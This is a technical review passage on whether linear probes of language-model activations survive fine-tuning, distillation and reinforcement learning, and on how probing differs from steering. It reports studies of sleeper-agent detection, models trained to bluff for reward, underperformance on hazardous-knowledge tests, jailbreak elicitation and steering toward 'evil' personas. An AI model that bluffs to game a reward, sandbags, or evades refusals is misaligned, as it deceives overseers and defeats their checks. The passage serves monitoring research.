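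The cutoff transferred less well than the ranking. After distillation, the same probes flagged 38–68% of the benign prompts, compared with 29–42% before, although the AUROC changed by no more than 0.042. Scores seem to have shifted upward in both classes.

Scores can also shift because the texts change. When Tsatsos set the cutoff to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, the same cutoff caught only 19 to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones, though the model hadn't changed. A researcher who switches evaluation sets partway through a training run could easily mistake such a shift for an effect of training.

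### Earlier evidence of transfer

Researchers had already moved probe directions between related models. Anthropic built probes for sleeper agents from generic pairs, such as the answers "yes" and "no" to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. These probes detected, with an AUROC above 0.99, when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Tsatsos notes that the directions worked across sleeper agents that had different hidden goals but shared a base model, and failed across different base models. Transfer between models trained from the same base is slightly different from transfer between a starting model and its later checkpoints.

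Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested transfer from base models to instruction-tuned ones more directly. They asked three base models for numbers that the tuned versions usually refuse to give, such as the average IQ of a country. They then fitted linear regressions to predict each answer from the base model's activation at the end of a neutral sentence about the country. They applied these probes to the instruction-tuned models and compared the predictions with the answers those models gave to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals.

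Many of the base-model probes did about as well as probes fitted to the tuned models, especially for countries. They often transferred much less well for political figures and invented names. In many of those cases, the tuned model's own probe also performed poorly, so the failure doesn't necessarily mean the direction changed. The answers might have changed too, since the labels came from the base model and the test answers from the tuned one.

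Shrivastava and Holtzman measured success by Pearson correlation. Like AUROC, it doesn't change if every prediction doubles or rises by the same amount, so a frozen probe could predict every IQ 20 points too high and still have a perfect correlation.

### Why LoRA results look worse

LoRA changes far fewer weights than distillation, yet Duan found larger losses in probe performance after LoRA. The study covered 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and fitting run. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, cut AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases. LoRA did so in 43% of cases, and QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantised model, did so in 54%.

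The property mattered a great deal. The table covers all the updates together. Its d′ column converts the median AUROCs and is only approximate.

| Property | Median starting AUROC | Median change | Change in d′ | Cases with a drop of at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information in the text | 0.848 | −0.089 | −31% | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −12% | 36% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −12% | 21% |
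| Requests the model should refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | −8% | 8% |

Duan emphasises the sevenfold difference between the top and bottom of the last column. Part of that difference comes from the AUROC scale, and it is only about fourfold when measured in d′.

Duan's results are close to Tsatsos's in the bottom row, where both studies used XSTest prompts and found small losses. The studies differ more on other properties, and they still differ on harmful requests from a different dataset. The choice of token may contribute to the difference. Duan reads the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, and fine-tuning on new replies may affect that token more than it affects an average over several tokens of plain text. In a check of 12 cases, probes that read the response lost more than those that read the prompt (0.082 compared with 0.030).

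Duan also refitted the probe in 42 cases, which recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. By the rule above, the directions had moved but the classes were still about as separable as before. Duan then repaired the frozen probes without new labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the frozen probes to the mapped activations. This met Duan's repair criterion in all 111 cases that needed repair. For the personal-information probes, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

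This repair suits a monitor that has to keep detecting harmful requests, but it is risky for a probe that measures the effect of training. If training made the model more deceptive on the prompts used to fit the map, mapping the new activations back to the old ones would remove some of the change the researcher wanted to measure. It is safer to fit the map on neutral text and report the scores with and without the map.

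### Reinforcement learning

Ravulapalli and Chadha studied a coding run that used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model generates several answers to a prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. Holding their probe fixed reduced its accuracy by 0.078, about half of the total drop.

That 0.078 loss in accuracy may come partly or wholly from a common shift in the activations rather than from rotation. The probe chooses among 25 candidate words, and such a shift can add different amounts to their scores and so change which word ranks highest. Subtracting each checkpoint's mean activation before applying the frozen probe would show how much of the loss comes from a shift. It is also unclear how much the information itself weakened. In a test with ten name–item pairs per prompt, the same paper reports no detectable trend in the refit probe, even though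 the model's own recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared the directions that separate mathematics problems from trivia questions in two versions of Qwen3-0.6B, the base model and a public checkpoint trained with GRPO on school-level mathematics. The study used 200 prompts of each type, with similar lengths. At each of the 28 layers, Nabi computed the difference between the mean activations of the two groups. The cosine between the base model's direction and the GRPO model's averaged 0.453 across layers and fell to about 0.17 in the middle ones. The weights of separately fitted logistic probes had an average cosine of 0.445. The best refit probe still had an AUROC of 1.00.

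A cosine of 0.453 is an angle of 63 degrees, which would reduce the frozen AUROC in the worked example from 0.998 to 0.90. But Nabi didn't apply the base model's direction to the GRPO checkpoint, so the actual loss is unknown. It could be small, because the two groups were so far apart that a text-only classifier separated them with an AUROC of 0.991. It is also unclear whether the separation weakened, because the refit probes scored at the ceiling.

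Two random directions in a space of 1,024 coordinates typically have a cosine of only about 0.03, so the two models' directions still have a lot in common. But even within the base model, the difference of means and the logistic weights had an average cosine of only 0.85. Nabi didn't describe rescaling the activations before comparing directions, so a few large coordinates may have dominated the result. The study shows that the geometry changed a lot, but it used no control directions, so it doesn't show that the change was specific to reasoning.

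### Reinforcement-learning checkpoints that barely changed

Tsatsos found that activations barely changed after reinforcement learning in a preliminary run with one checkpoint for each of the four base models. On XSTest prompts, the average cosine between a prompt's activations in the base model and in its checkpoint was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The cosine between the two models' safety directions was at least 0.999, and the probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. In Nabi's comparison, the cosine between activations was 0.987 at the first layer but 0.489 at the last.

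Tsatsos cites Mukherjee and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning changes only 5 to 30% of a model's parameters. The sparse autoencoder study of reinforcement learning described earlier also found slight and gradual changes. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the checkpoints that Nabi and Ravulapalli and Chadha used also came from reinforcement learning. The share of parameters that change also doesn't show how large the changes are.

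The choice of text may matter more. Tsatsos measured the last eight tokens of short safety questions, before the model began to answer. A reward for solving problems could change how the model works through a solution while hardly affecting how it processes such a question. Nabi's prompts included problems from GSM8K, the dataset used for the reward. Training length may also matter. Ravulapalli and Chadha's frozen probe lost accuracy steadily over a run of 2,400 steps, so a shorter or gentler run might have barely reduced its accuracy.

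Technical differences could also contribute. The activations in Tsatsos's preliminary run differed from the base model's by 0.6 to 1.8% of their length, not far above the maximum rounding error of a single bfloat16 number, about 0.4%. Tsatsos kept less complete records of that run and didn't note which of three available checkpoints represented one family. Nabi ran the base model on a custom implementation and did not train the GRPO checkpoint, so differences in software or in undocumented training might account for some of the drift. Running all these checkpoints through the same code, on the same prompts, and in the same coordinate system would settle the question.

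Tsatsos left the reinforcement-learning checkpoints out of the main study, reasoning that a model that has barely changed can't show whether a probe still works after fine-tuning. Validating a frozen probe on a short pilot run has the same problem. Reporting the average cosine between old and new activations next to the AUROC would let readers judge how demanding the test was. Even a demanding test on ordinary fine-tuning is little help if the probe's score is part of the training objective, because the objective then directly rewards moving the activations along the probe's direction.

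### When only the prompt changes

A frozen probe can fail even if the model's weights don't change. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) adapted Gemma 2 2B to label toxic comments by changing only its context. They compared rewriting the instruction text, placing learned vectors before the input (prompt tuning), and giving learned vectors to every attention layer (prefix tuning).

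A probe for the five comment labels was fitted to activations recorded under the original instruction, then applied to activations recorded under adapted versions of it. Its F1 score, which measures how well the predicted set of labels matches the true one (1 is a perfect match), was 0.77 to 0.83 under the original instruction but only 0.16 to 0.73 under the adapted ones. Refitting the probe brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.80, so the activations still contained the information about the labels.

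The researchers then replaced the adapted instruction with padding of the same length, which taught the model nothing and made it worse at the task. The frozen probe also did worse with the padding, so its failure on the adapted versions is not good evidence that it had detected anything about what the model had learned.

The activations had also moved in similar ways. Aleksandrov and colleagues measured how much of the movement was common to all comments by dividing the squared length of the average displacement by the average squared length:

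η = ‖mean of dᵢ‖² / mean of ‖dᵢ‖²

Here dᵢ is the displacement of the activation for comment i. If every activation moves by the same vector, η is 1. At layer 6, η was 0.95 for padding and between 0.96 and 0.98 for the three methods. At layer 18, η was 0.48 for padding and between 0.57 and 0.68 for the three methods. So a change of context moves all the activations in mostly the same way early in the network, but later the movement depends much more on the comment.

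A researcher can compute this measure for any checkpoint without labels, by comparing the checkpoint's activations with the starting model's on the same texts. A value near 1 suggests that the frozen probe's ranking is preserved but that its cutoff needs checking. The ranking may also be preserved at a lower value, because the remaining movement may lie in directions that the probe ignores.

The F1 score depends on the probe's cutoffs, so some of the loss under padding may come from the common shift alone. Resetting the cutoffs for each context would show how much. The effect of padding is another reason to keep the prompt layout fixed in a fine-tuning study, including the number of tokens before the text. If the fine-tuned model needs a longer system prompt, the researcher can run the starting model with padding of the same length and use those scores as the baseline.

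## When the probe and the model's behaviour disagree

A frozen probe is most informative when it disagrees with the model's answers. If the two always agreed, counting the answers would be enough. But a faulty measurement would also produce disagreement, so the researcher needs further tests to find the cause.

### Four combinations

Comparing a later checkpoint with the starting model gives one of four results:

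| Behaviour | Probe reading | Possible explanations | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Training left the property alone, or both measurements miss the change | Apply both to a copy deliberately trained to have the trait |
| Changed | Changed | The model represents things differently, or the probe is responding to the new answers | Run identical text through both checkpoints, including answers the model wouldn't choose |
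| Changed | Same | The model still represents the property but its answers no longer depend on it, or the probe relies on a surface cue | Compare with a text-only baseline, then retrain briefly to see whether the old behaviour returns |
| Same | Changed | Activations have drifted, or the model has changed in a way the test prompts don't bring out | Compare with a control run on neutral data, then try new kinds of prompt |

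What counts as a disagreement depends on what the probe measures. A dishonesty probe should give higher scores when the model starts lying. A probe for a fact about the prompt, such as whether a statement is true, should keep separating true statements from false ones even if the model stops reporting the difference. A probe's AUROC and its reading at the cutoff can also belong in different rows of the table, as they did for Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing models.

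### A reward that favours bluffing

The main task in that study is to decide whether a goal can be derived from given facts and rules. In a small example, the facts are p1 and p2, and the goal is p4. One rule derives p3 from p1 and p2, another derives p4 from p3, and a third derives p5 from p6. The goal is derivable, but changing the second rule so that p4 requires p6 makes it underivable, because no fact or rule supplies p6. The actual problems, written in a simple form of the logic language Datalog, have 20 such symbols. Each derivable problem has an underivable twin that differs in one symbol, so the two match in length, facts and number of rules.

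The model answers DERIVABLE and gives a proof, or answers UNDERIVABLE and lists everything that does follow from the facts. A program checks the proof or list. A valid proof earns a reward of 1, a valid list earns r, and an invalid list earns nothing. DERIVABLE without a valid proof still earns b = 0.6. Bottman and Oblomkov included this reward on purpose, to imitate claims that can't be checked when assigning a reward, such as the claim that a piece of code has no bugs. An underivable problem has no valid proof, so answering DERIVABLE is a bluff that always earns 0.6.

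An honest attempt earns r only if the list is valid, which happened 77% of the time in the starting model. With r = 0.311, an attempt earns 0.24 on average. In a GRPO group of eight answers, with two bluffs and six attempts, the expected average reward is 0.33. A bluff earns 0.27 more than this, and an attempt earns 0.09 less on average, so training makes bluffs more common. With r = 0.97, an attempt earns 0.75 on average and training favours honesty. The ratio of an attempt's average reward to a bluff's reward is pr/b, where p is the starting success rate. It is 0.40 in the first case and 1.25 in the second.

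Bottman and Oblomkov started with a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that they had already fine-tuned on the task. It labelled 99% of held-out underivable problems as underivable. At a ratio of 0.40, that share fell to 65% after 20 steps of reinforcement learning and to zero after 40. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as 20% or fewer honest answers.

At values just below 1, the outcome depended on whether practice improved the attempts. At 0.95, all four runs with the checker fell to between 6 and 48% honest, then recovered to between 68 and 85% as more of their lists became valid. The four control runs all collapsed. They replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at the starting model's success rate.

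The collapsed models also kept answering DERIVABLE on at least 97.5% of derivable problems. They therefore gave nearly every problem the same verdict, so the verdicts alone couldn't show whether the models still distinguished the two kinds of problem.

### The probe on collapsed and surviving models

Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a logistic regression probe to the starting model's activations at the last token of the prompt. They used 70% of 800 problems for fitting and chose the layer with the highest accuracy on the rest, which was layer 27 at 99%. They then applied this probe unchanged to the trained models, and also fitted a new probe at the same layer for each one.

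The probe classifies a problem as derivable if its score is above 0. In the ten collapsed models trained from this starting model, mean scores were between +22 and +27 for derivable problems and between +2 and +13 for underivable ones. In the models that ended honest, the means for underivable problems were between −18 and −9. Because of this upward shift, the old cutoff of 0 misclassified 55 to 98% of underivable problems, while the AUROC stayed at 0.92 to 0.99.

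The table shows some of the runs. Depth is the number of levels in the proofs, and "honest" is the share of underivable problems that the model called underivable.

| Run | Honest | Refit accuracy | Frozen accuracy | Frozen AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 2, ratio 0.40 | 0% | 97.5% | 50.8% | 0.916 |
| Depth 2, ratio 0.95, lottery | 1% | 97.9% | 72.5% | 0.987 |
| Depth 2, ratio 0.93 | 35% | 98.3% | 87.1% | 0.999 |
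| Depth 2, ratio 0.95, recovered from 6% | 68% | 97.9% | 91.2% | 0.998 |
| Depth 2, ratio 3.00 | 100% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 1.000 |
| Depth 3, ratio 0.50 | 0% | 89.2% | 50.8% | 0.895 |
| Depth 3, ratio 2.00 | 93% | 89.2% | 92.1% | 0.972 |

The cutoff reading moved with the model's answers while the ranking continued to reflect the truth, so a study has to report both, preferably with the mean score of each class. A reader who saw only the frozen accuracy in the first row would probably conclude that the model could no longer tell the two kinds of problem apart, while one who saw only the refit accuracy might not suspect any change.

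The share of problems that the probe placed above its cutoff matched the model's answers only roughly, so it is a poor estimate of how often a model bluffs. In the run that ended 35% honest, the model bluffed on 65% of underivable problems, but the probe can have placed at most about 26% of them above the cutoff.

The ranking also degraded somewhat. In the most strongly affected model, the frozen probe's AUROC of 0.916 corresponds to a d′ of about 2 if the scores are roughly normal, while the refit accuracy of 97.5% corresponds to about 3.9, so the old direction captured only about half of the available separation. Frozen probes at layer 25 did better, with AUROCs of at least 0.99 in all ten collapsed models, but nobody could have known beforehand to prefer that layer.

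The depth-3 results are weaker. The best probe on that starting model, at layer 29, was 90% accurate. Its AUROC was 0.895 to 0.953 in the six runs that collapsed, compared with about 0.97 in the honest runs. Refit probes were still 88 to 90% accurate, so the information was about as easy to recover, but the original direction recovered less of it.

### Truth or the coming answer

The models write their verdict first, so the last prompt token comes immediately before it. The starting model's verdict was correct on almost every problem. A probe fitted on that model couldn't separate "the goal is derivable" from "the next word will be DERIVABLE", and its score may have combined the two.

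As an invented example, suppose that

s = 8T + 12A

where T is +1 for a derivable problem and −1 for an underivable one, and A is +1 if the model is about to answer DERIVABLE and −1 if it isn't. In the starting model, the scores are +20 and −20. In a collapsed model A is always +1, so derivable problems stay at +20 and underivable ones rise to +4. The probe still ranks the problems perfectly, but all of them are above 0. The real scores in the collapsed models look much like this.

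Measurements of the starting model's gradients fit this explanation. Training on a derivable problem moved the verdict on underivable problems about as much as training on another underivable problem did (a ratio of 1.03). Bottman and Oblomkov compare this to shifting a single bias shared by both classes. Such a shift could change every answer without removing the information that distinguishes the problems.

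A partly collapsed model would allow a direct test of whether the probe's score depends in part on the answer the model is about to give. If it does, underivable problems on which the model bluffs should score higher than those it answers honestly. The probe would be better if it were fitted on data in which truth and answer differ, which could be collected by also telling the starting model always to answer DERIVABLE. Von Klinski and colleagues did something similar for lie detection, using forced-opposite questions.

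Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that a collapsed model "stops reporting the truth but still represents it". The evidence supports this for their depth-2 models, in the sense that a linear classifier can recover the truth. It doesn't establish that the model uses this information when it bluffs. The reward may also have helped preserve this information. A proved DERIVABLE still earned 1 and an unproved one only 0.6, so training still rewarded working out derivations.

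I expect less of the distinction to survive where training gives the model no such reason to keep it. In the study's programming task, for example, a claim that a program is correct earned the same reward whether or not it was true, but the probe results cover only Datalog. They also come from a single 3-billion-parameter model on a synthetic task, with a linear probe at one token position. Applying the probe at later tokens would show whether the distinction persists after the model has bluffed and begun its false proof.

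### Models that stop saying "I don't know"

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, found a similar disagreement after supervised fine-tuning. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, made it much less likely to admit that it couldn't answer a question. They tested the model on FalseQA, which contrasts answerable questions with ones built on false premises.

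Logistic regression probes fitted to the fine-tuned model separated the two kinds of question well at every layer. Probes fitted to the starting model also kept a high AUROC when applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model. Shi and colleagues infer that fine-tuning damaged the model's ability to express what it doesn't know but left its awareness of this intact.

The AUROC can't show whether unanswerable questions now score more like answerable ones, as underivable problems did in the Datalog study. It is also weak evidence that the geometry of the activations didn't change, since it can miss shifts and moderate rotations. A question's wording can also reveal a false premise, so the probes need a text-only baseline before their success counts as evidence of self-knowledge.

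In the study's retraining test, honesty recovered substantially after only 60 gradient steps on data that taught the model to decline unanswerable questions. So little training is unlikely to have rebuilt a lost ability from scratch. But a model can quickly learn to refuse more questions of every kind, and the paper's comparison of methods suggests that this was part of the recovery. On FalseQA, retraining of this kind raised the F1 score for identifying unanswerable questions from 56.5% to 68.6%, but narrowed the gap between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions from 23.3 to 20.9 points.

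If the two kinds of question were equally common, these figures mean the model went from refusing about 26% of answerable questions to about 65%. The result was better on RefuNQ, another set of answerable and unanswerable questions, where the gap widened from 17.1 to 32.5 points. A retraining test should therefore report the gap as well as the F1 score.

Shi and colleagues' repair returns selected neurons to their original weights, then adjusts them to work with the rest of the fine-tuned model. It widened the gap on four of five datasets. The repair is useful, but it can't show whether the fine-tuned model had kept its self-knowledge, because restoring old weights could bring back lost knowledge as well as suppressed behaviour.

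### Fast suppression and slow drift

Whether a suppressed ability survives depends on how long training continues. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this in small transformers trained on an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, each symbol had six interchangeable expansions, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of them.

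The share of deleted expansions in generated text fell quickly from one half to nearly zero. To find out whether the models still represented them, Luo and colleagues swapped a kept expansion for a deleted one with the same meaning and compared the activations. These remained almost identical until fine-tuning had run for orders of magnitude more steps. The models could also still use deleted expansions in their context to predict what came next. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because it shows the information affected the models' predictions.

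The researchers attribute the two speeds to different kinds of weight change. With the Adam optimiser, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η. If successive steps agree in direction, the weight moves ηt in t steps. If their directions are random, it typically moves only η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is therefore

consistent steps: t = D/η

random steps: t = (D/η)²

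Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should thus delay suppression tenfold and the loss of the representation a hundredfold. Runs at three learning rates matched both predictions. In another experiment, the researchers changed the loss function so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. The representations deteriorated on the same schedule, so continued suppression wasn't the cause.

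Bottman and Oblomkov's runs lasted at most 160 steps for most models, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. If reinforcement learning behaves like the supervised fine-tuning that Luo and colleagues studied, those runs probably ended long before slow drift could erase much. But Luo and colleagues didn't study reinforcement learning, and they didn't test how long a probe fitted before fine-tuning would keep working.

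They did use retraining to distinguish suppression from loss. Before the slow drift set in, models retrained on the full grammar recovered all but the lowest of its four levels faster than a new model could learn them. After the drift, most of this advantage was gone. But retraining was already taking longer while a linear probe could still read the representations almost perfectly, because the models had more suppression to undo. Slow recovery is therefore weak evidence that information was lost. The retraining times also come from a single seed.

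A bilingual experiment gave similar results. Luo and colleagues trained a model with about 34 million parameters on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French almost disappeared from its output in fewer than 100 steps, but its representation of French sentences began to deteriorate only after that. Retraining restored French immediately if it started before this deterioration, and much more slowly if it started afterwards. They also gave the same retraining to a model that had learned only English. Such a control is important in any retraining test, since fast learning could otherwise be mistaken for recovery. In larger coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, they found the two timescales only in some cases.

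If reinforcement learning has taught a model to bluff, retraining should start with supervised examples. A model that has fully collapsed into bluffing almost never answers honestly, so reinforcement learning has almost no honest answers to reward and could fail even if the model still represents the truth.

The opposite disagreement appeared late in the grammar experiment, when the internal measurement changed but the measured behaviour barely did. The models had long since stopped generating deleted expansions, so that measure of behaviour was almost flat while the representations deteriorated. The researchers exposed the change by prompting the models with the first half of a sequence written partly with deleted expansions. The models had earlier completed most such sequences correctly, but late in fine-tuning they increasingly wrote second halves that didn't fit the first.

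## How measuring with a probe differs from steering

When a probe and a model's behaviour disagree, a researcher may want to steer the model along the probe's direction and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Reading and steering use similar-looking formulas, so researchers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

### What steering does to the score

A probe computes

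s = w · h + b

and leaves the activation alone. Steering replaces the activation with

h′ = h + av

where v is the steering vector and a sets its strength. The later layers then work from h′. If the probe reads the layer where the researcher adds the vector, the score becomes

s′ = w · (h + av) + b = s + a(w · v)

The change depends only on a, w and v. It would be the same if the later layers ignored the added vector completely.

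Take the earlier invented probe with w = (2, 1) and b = −5, and an honest example with activation (0, 2) and a score of −3. With a = 1, two steering vectors give these results:

| Steering vector v | w · v | New activation | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), equal to w | 5 | (2, 3) | 2 |
| (1, −2), at right angles to w | 0 | (1, 0) | −3 |

In the first row, the score crosses the cutoff of 0 before the model has written anything, so a score taken while steering along the probe's own direction can't show that the steering worked. In the second row, the score would stay at −3 even if the vector made the model lie every time.

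If the model writes a new answer while steered, the probe's score also changes because the words are different. A researcher can isolate the effect of the new words by subtracting a(w · v) from the score, or by running the saved answer through the model again with steering off.

The calculation changes when the probe reads a later layer, because the layers in between respond to the added vector. For a small push, the later activation changes by about aJv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the later activation with respect to the earlier one. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, use the same approximation to estimate how steering changes the model's next-token scores. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries the added vector forward, so J can be written as I + M, where I is the identity matrix and M is the response of the layers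 in between. The score then changes by about

a(w · v) + a(w · Mv)

Here w belongs to the probe at the later layer. The first term is again automatic, and only the second comes from the model's response. Suppose w · v is 1 and w · Mv is −0.6. The score rises by 0.4a even though the model has cancelled more than half of the push. If v is at right angles to w, the whole change comes from the model's response. Even then, the response is internal, so the researcher still has to check the output to see whether the behaviour changed.

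### Why a good classifier can steer badly

The weights that a classifier uses to cancel noise are no help in steering. Suppose the class means differ by Δμ = (2, 0), and the normally distributed noise within each class has variance 2 in the first coordinate, variance 1 in the second and covariance 1 between them. With Σ as the covariance matrix of this noise, the direction that logistic regression approaches is

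w = Σ⁻¹Δμ = (2, −2)

The probe along w has an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.84 for a probe along Δμ. But the classes differ only in the first coordinate. If the model's behaviour also depends only on that coordinate, a push along w has 71% of the effect of an equally long push along Δμ, so the better classifier is the worse steering vector in this example.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions running from one end of this example to the other:

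w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

When λ is small, the direction corrects for noise, and as λ grows it approaches Δμ. Strong steering can change behaviour just by disrupting the model, so the directions were compared at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best classifiers had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and the difference of means had 0.60 to 0.89. But the direction that steered best was closer to the difference of means than to the best classifier in all six combinations of model and property. For truthfulness, steering with the best classifier changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as steering with the difference of means, though for sentiment the two steered about equally well.

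The gap also arises because the later layers are insensitive to most directions. Shafran and Geva estimate that the output's sensitivity is concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Linear probes often point partly outside this subspace. When Shafran and Geva confined their probes to this subspace, a combined score for steering and fluency rose by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, while median classification accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%.

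Such a restricted probe could suit a fine-tuning study, since it reads only directions that the output is sensitive to. But the subspace depends on the text and on the later layers' weights, which fine-tuning changes. The directions that most promoted a given concept in different contexts usually had a cosine similarity below 0.2, so a steering test that succeeds on one set of prompts may fail on another.

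### Detection without control

A model can also represent a property that has little influence on the behaviour being studied. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented entities, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. A linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but the model still made up answers about invented places. Steering along the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of question made it refuse even less often.

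They also took a detection direction and a refusal direction from the weights that turn activations into next-token scores. The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. By the formula above, steering along the refusal direction would raise the detection score only 12% as much as steering equally far along the detection direction. A researcher watching the detection score would see little change even if the model began refusing.

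Output format gave the opposite result. The model always wrapped its JSON in code-block markers, and one direction distinguished wrapped from clean output. Adding this direction also removed the markers on every query, while none of 100 random directions had this effect. So the same direction can both detect and control a property, at least for a simple choice of format. The angle between separately built detection and control directions doesn't predict whether one direction can do both, because many nearly perpendicular directions can detect the same property.

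A probe's high accuracy doesn't predict whether steering with it will work. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compares two probes at the same layer, one for eagerness to use tools and one for willingness to take risks. They explained 79.2% and 79.5% of the variance in their respective labels. Steering with the tool-use vector increased tool use, but the risk vector only suppressed behaviour. Layer, accuracy and vector length can't explain the difference, because they were nearly the same for both probes.

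Nguyen and colleagues tried steering Llama-3.3-70B with their evaluation-awareness probes to stop it underperforming on questions about hazardous knowledge. Instructions to underperform had cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering recovered less than 5% of this loss, while adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the model was in real use recovered 83%. Two features of the experiment weaken this as evidence against the probe directions. The steering vectors had length 1 and were applied at strengths no higher than 1, which may be a very small change to the activations of a model this size. The model had also been told to underperform, so any internal representation of being tested may have had little effect on its answers.

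Palit and colleagues removed parts of a model's computation and measured how this changed a probe's score and the next token. In Gemma-2-2B, they identified sparse features that contributed to a toxicity probe's score but not to the next token. Removing them cut the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any predicted tokens. Removing features that contributed only to the next token changed it every time and left the average score at 101.8. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed a quarter of the tokens. The test covers only one token per prompt, so features that didn't affect that token could still affect later ones.

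### Removing a direction

Successful steering shows that a push can change behaviour, but the model may not normally use that direction to produce it. Removing the direction, also called ablation, is a more direct test of whether it does. If ŵ is w scaled to length 1, ablation replaces the activation with

h′ = h − ŵ(ŵ · h)

After the activation's component along w is removed, w · h′ is zero, so the probe gives every text the same score, b. We therefore have to look at the model's behaviour to see whether the removal mattered.

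Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, used this test to study capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. They computed each direction as the difference in mean activations between cases where the model gave in and cases where it held firm on the same question. Before collecting data, they set a minimum AUROC of 0.70 for a usable direction. They then removed each direction at every layer and tested the model on held-out questions.

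| Model | AUROC | Change in rate of giving in (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | below 0.70 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

The reduction in Qwen2.5-7B is about a quarter of the original rate, which is good evidence that the direction contributes to the behaviour, along with other parts of the model. Aamir and Bin Adil also conclude that probe quality predicts causal relevance. Three models are too few to establish this, and the interval for the smallest model includes a reduction as large as Qwen2.5-7B's. Galeone and colleagues' detector is a clear counterexample to any general rule that better probes are more causally relevant, because it detects perfectly but has only a weak causal effect.

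An independent researcher's forum post proposes that checks on safety probes should include removing the probe's direction from the model's activations. It reports tests in several model families of refusal and sycophancy directions found by difference of means and by logistic regression. Steering along the directions changed the behaviour in every case, but removing them often didn't reduce it. In Gemma 2, removing the difference-of-means direction for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, whereas removing the logistic-regression direction lowered it. In Llama 3, only removal of the difference-of-means direction reduced sycophancy.

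The post attributes the failures of the difference of means to a confounder, such as formality or sentence length, that varies within each class and also differs between them. In Gemma, taking out the main direction of within-class variation before fitting changed the effect of removal from +3 points to −17, which supports the explanation for that model. The post recommends comparing the original and corrected directions at every checkpoint and using the corrected one if their cosine is below 0.80.

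The general point is sound, but the specific rule needs independent testing. The post sets the threshold using the same results it is meant to explain, and covers only two behaviours. It also reports an AUROC of at least 0.91 throughout, but its results table gives 0.49 for one Mistral direction. Picking a new direction at each checkpoint would give up the main advantage of a frozen probe.

Removing a direction can leave the model's behavior unchanged even when the model uses that direction, because other layers may restore the missing information or the model may have a second copy elsewhere. A null result therefore doesn't prove that the direction had no role.

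### Persona vectors

Persona vectors are the best-known example of using the same direction for measurement, steering and training. Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 as directions for character traits such as sycophancy, "evil" and a tendency to hallucinate. Lambert (2026) describes the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training.

The persona vector method starts from a short description of the trait. A language model writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The model under study answers questions under both, and the researcher averages its activations over the tokens of each response. The persona vector v is the difference between the two groups' means, as in a difference-of-means probe, but researchers choose the layer where steering has the strongest effect, so the vector might not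 be the best available detector. Because the system prompts differ, the vector may also partly reflect the instruction to show the trait, as described earlier for instruction pairs.

To steer, the researcher adds αv at every generated token. With the "evil" vector, an α of 0.5 makes the model's advice slightly less ethical, 1.5 leads the model to suggest manipulation and harm, and 2.5 produces extreme content. A negative α suppresses the trait. Lambert also describes later work by Feng and colleagues on ten personality vectors. For nine of them, a linear fit of measured personality to steering strength explained more than 94% of the variance.

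For monitoring, the researcher projects the activation at the last prompt token onto v. According to Lambert, this predicts how strongly the coming response will show the trait. Chen and colleagues found that personality changes after fine-tuning correlated with shifts along the corresponding vectors. Such a shift, measured on the same texts and with v scaled to length 1, equals the change in the average score of a frozen probe with w = v. The correlation therefore directly supports using frozen directions to follow traits through training. It doesn't show that every model with a larger shift has more of the trait, and it applies to training that did not intervene on the direction.

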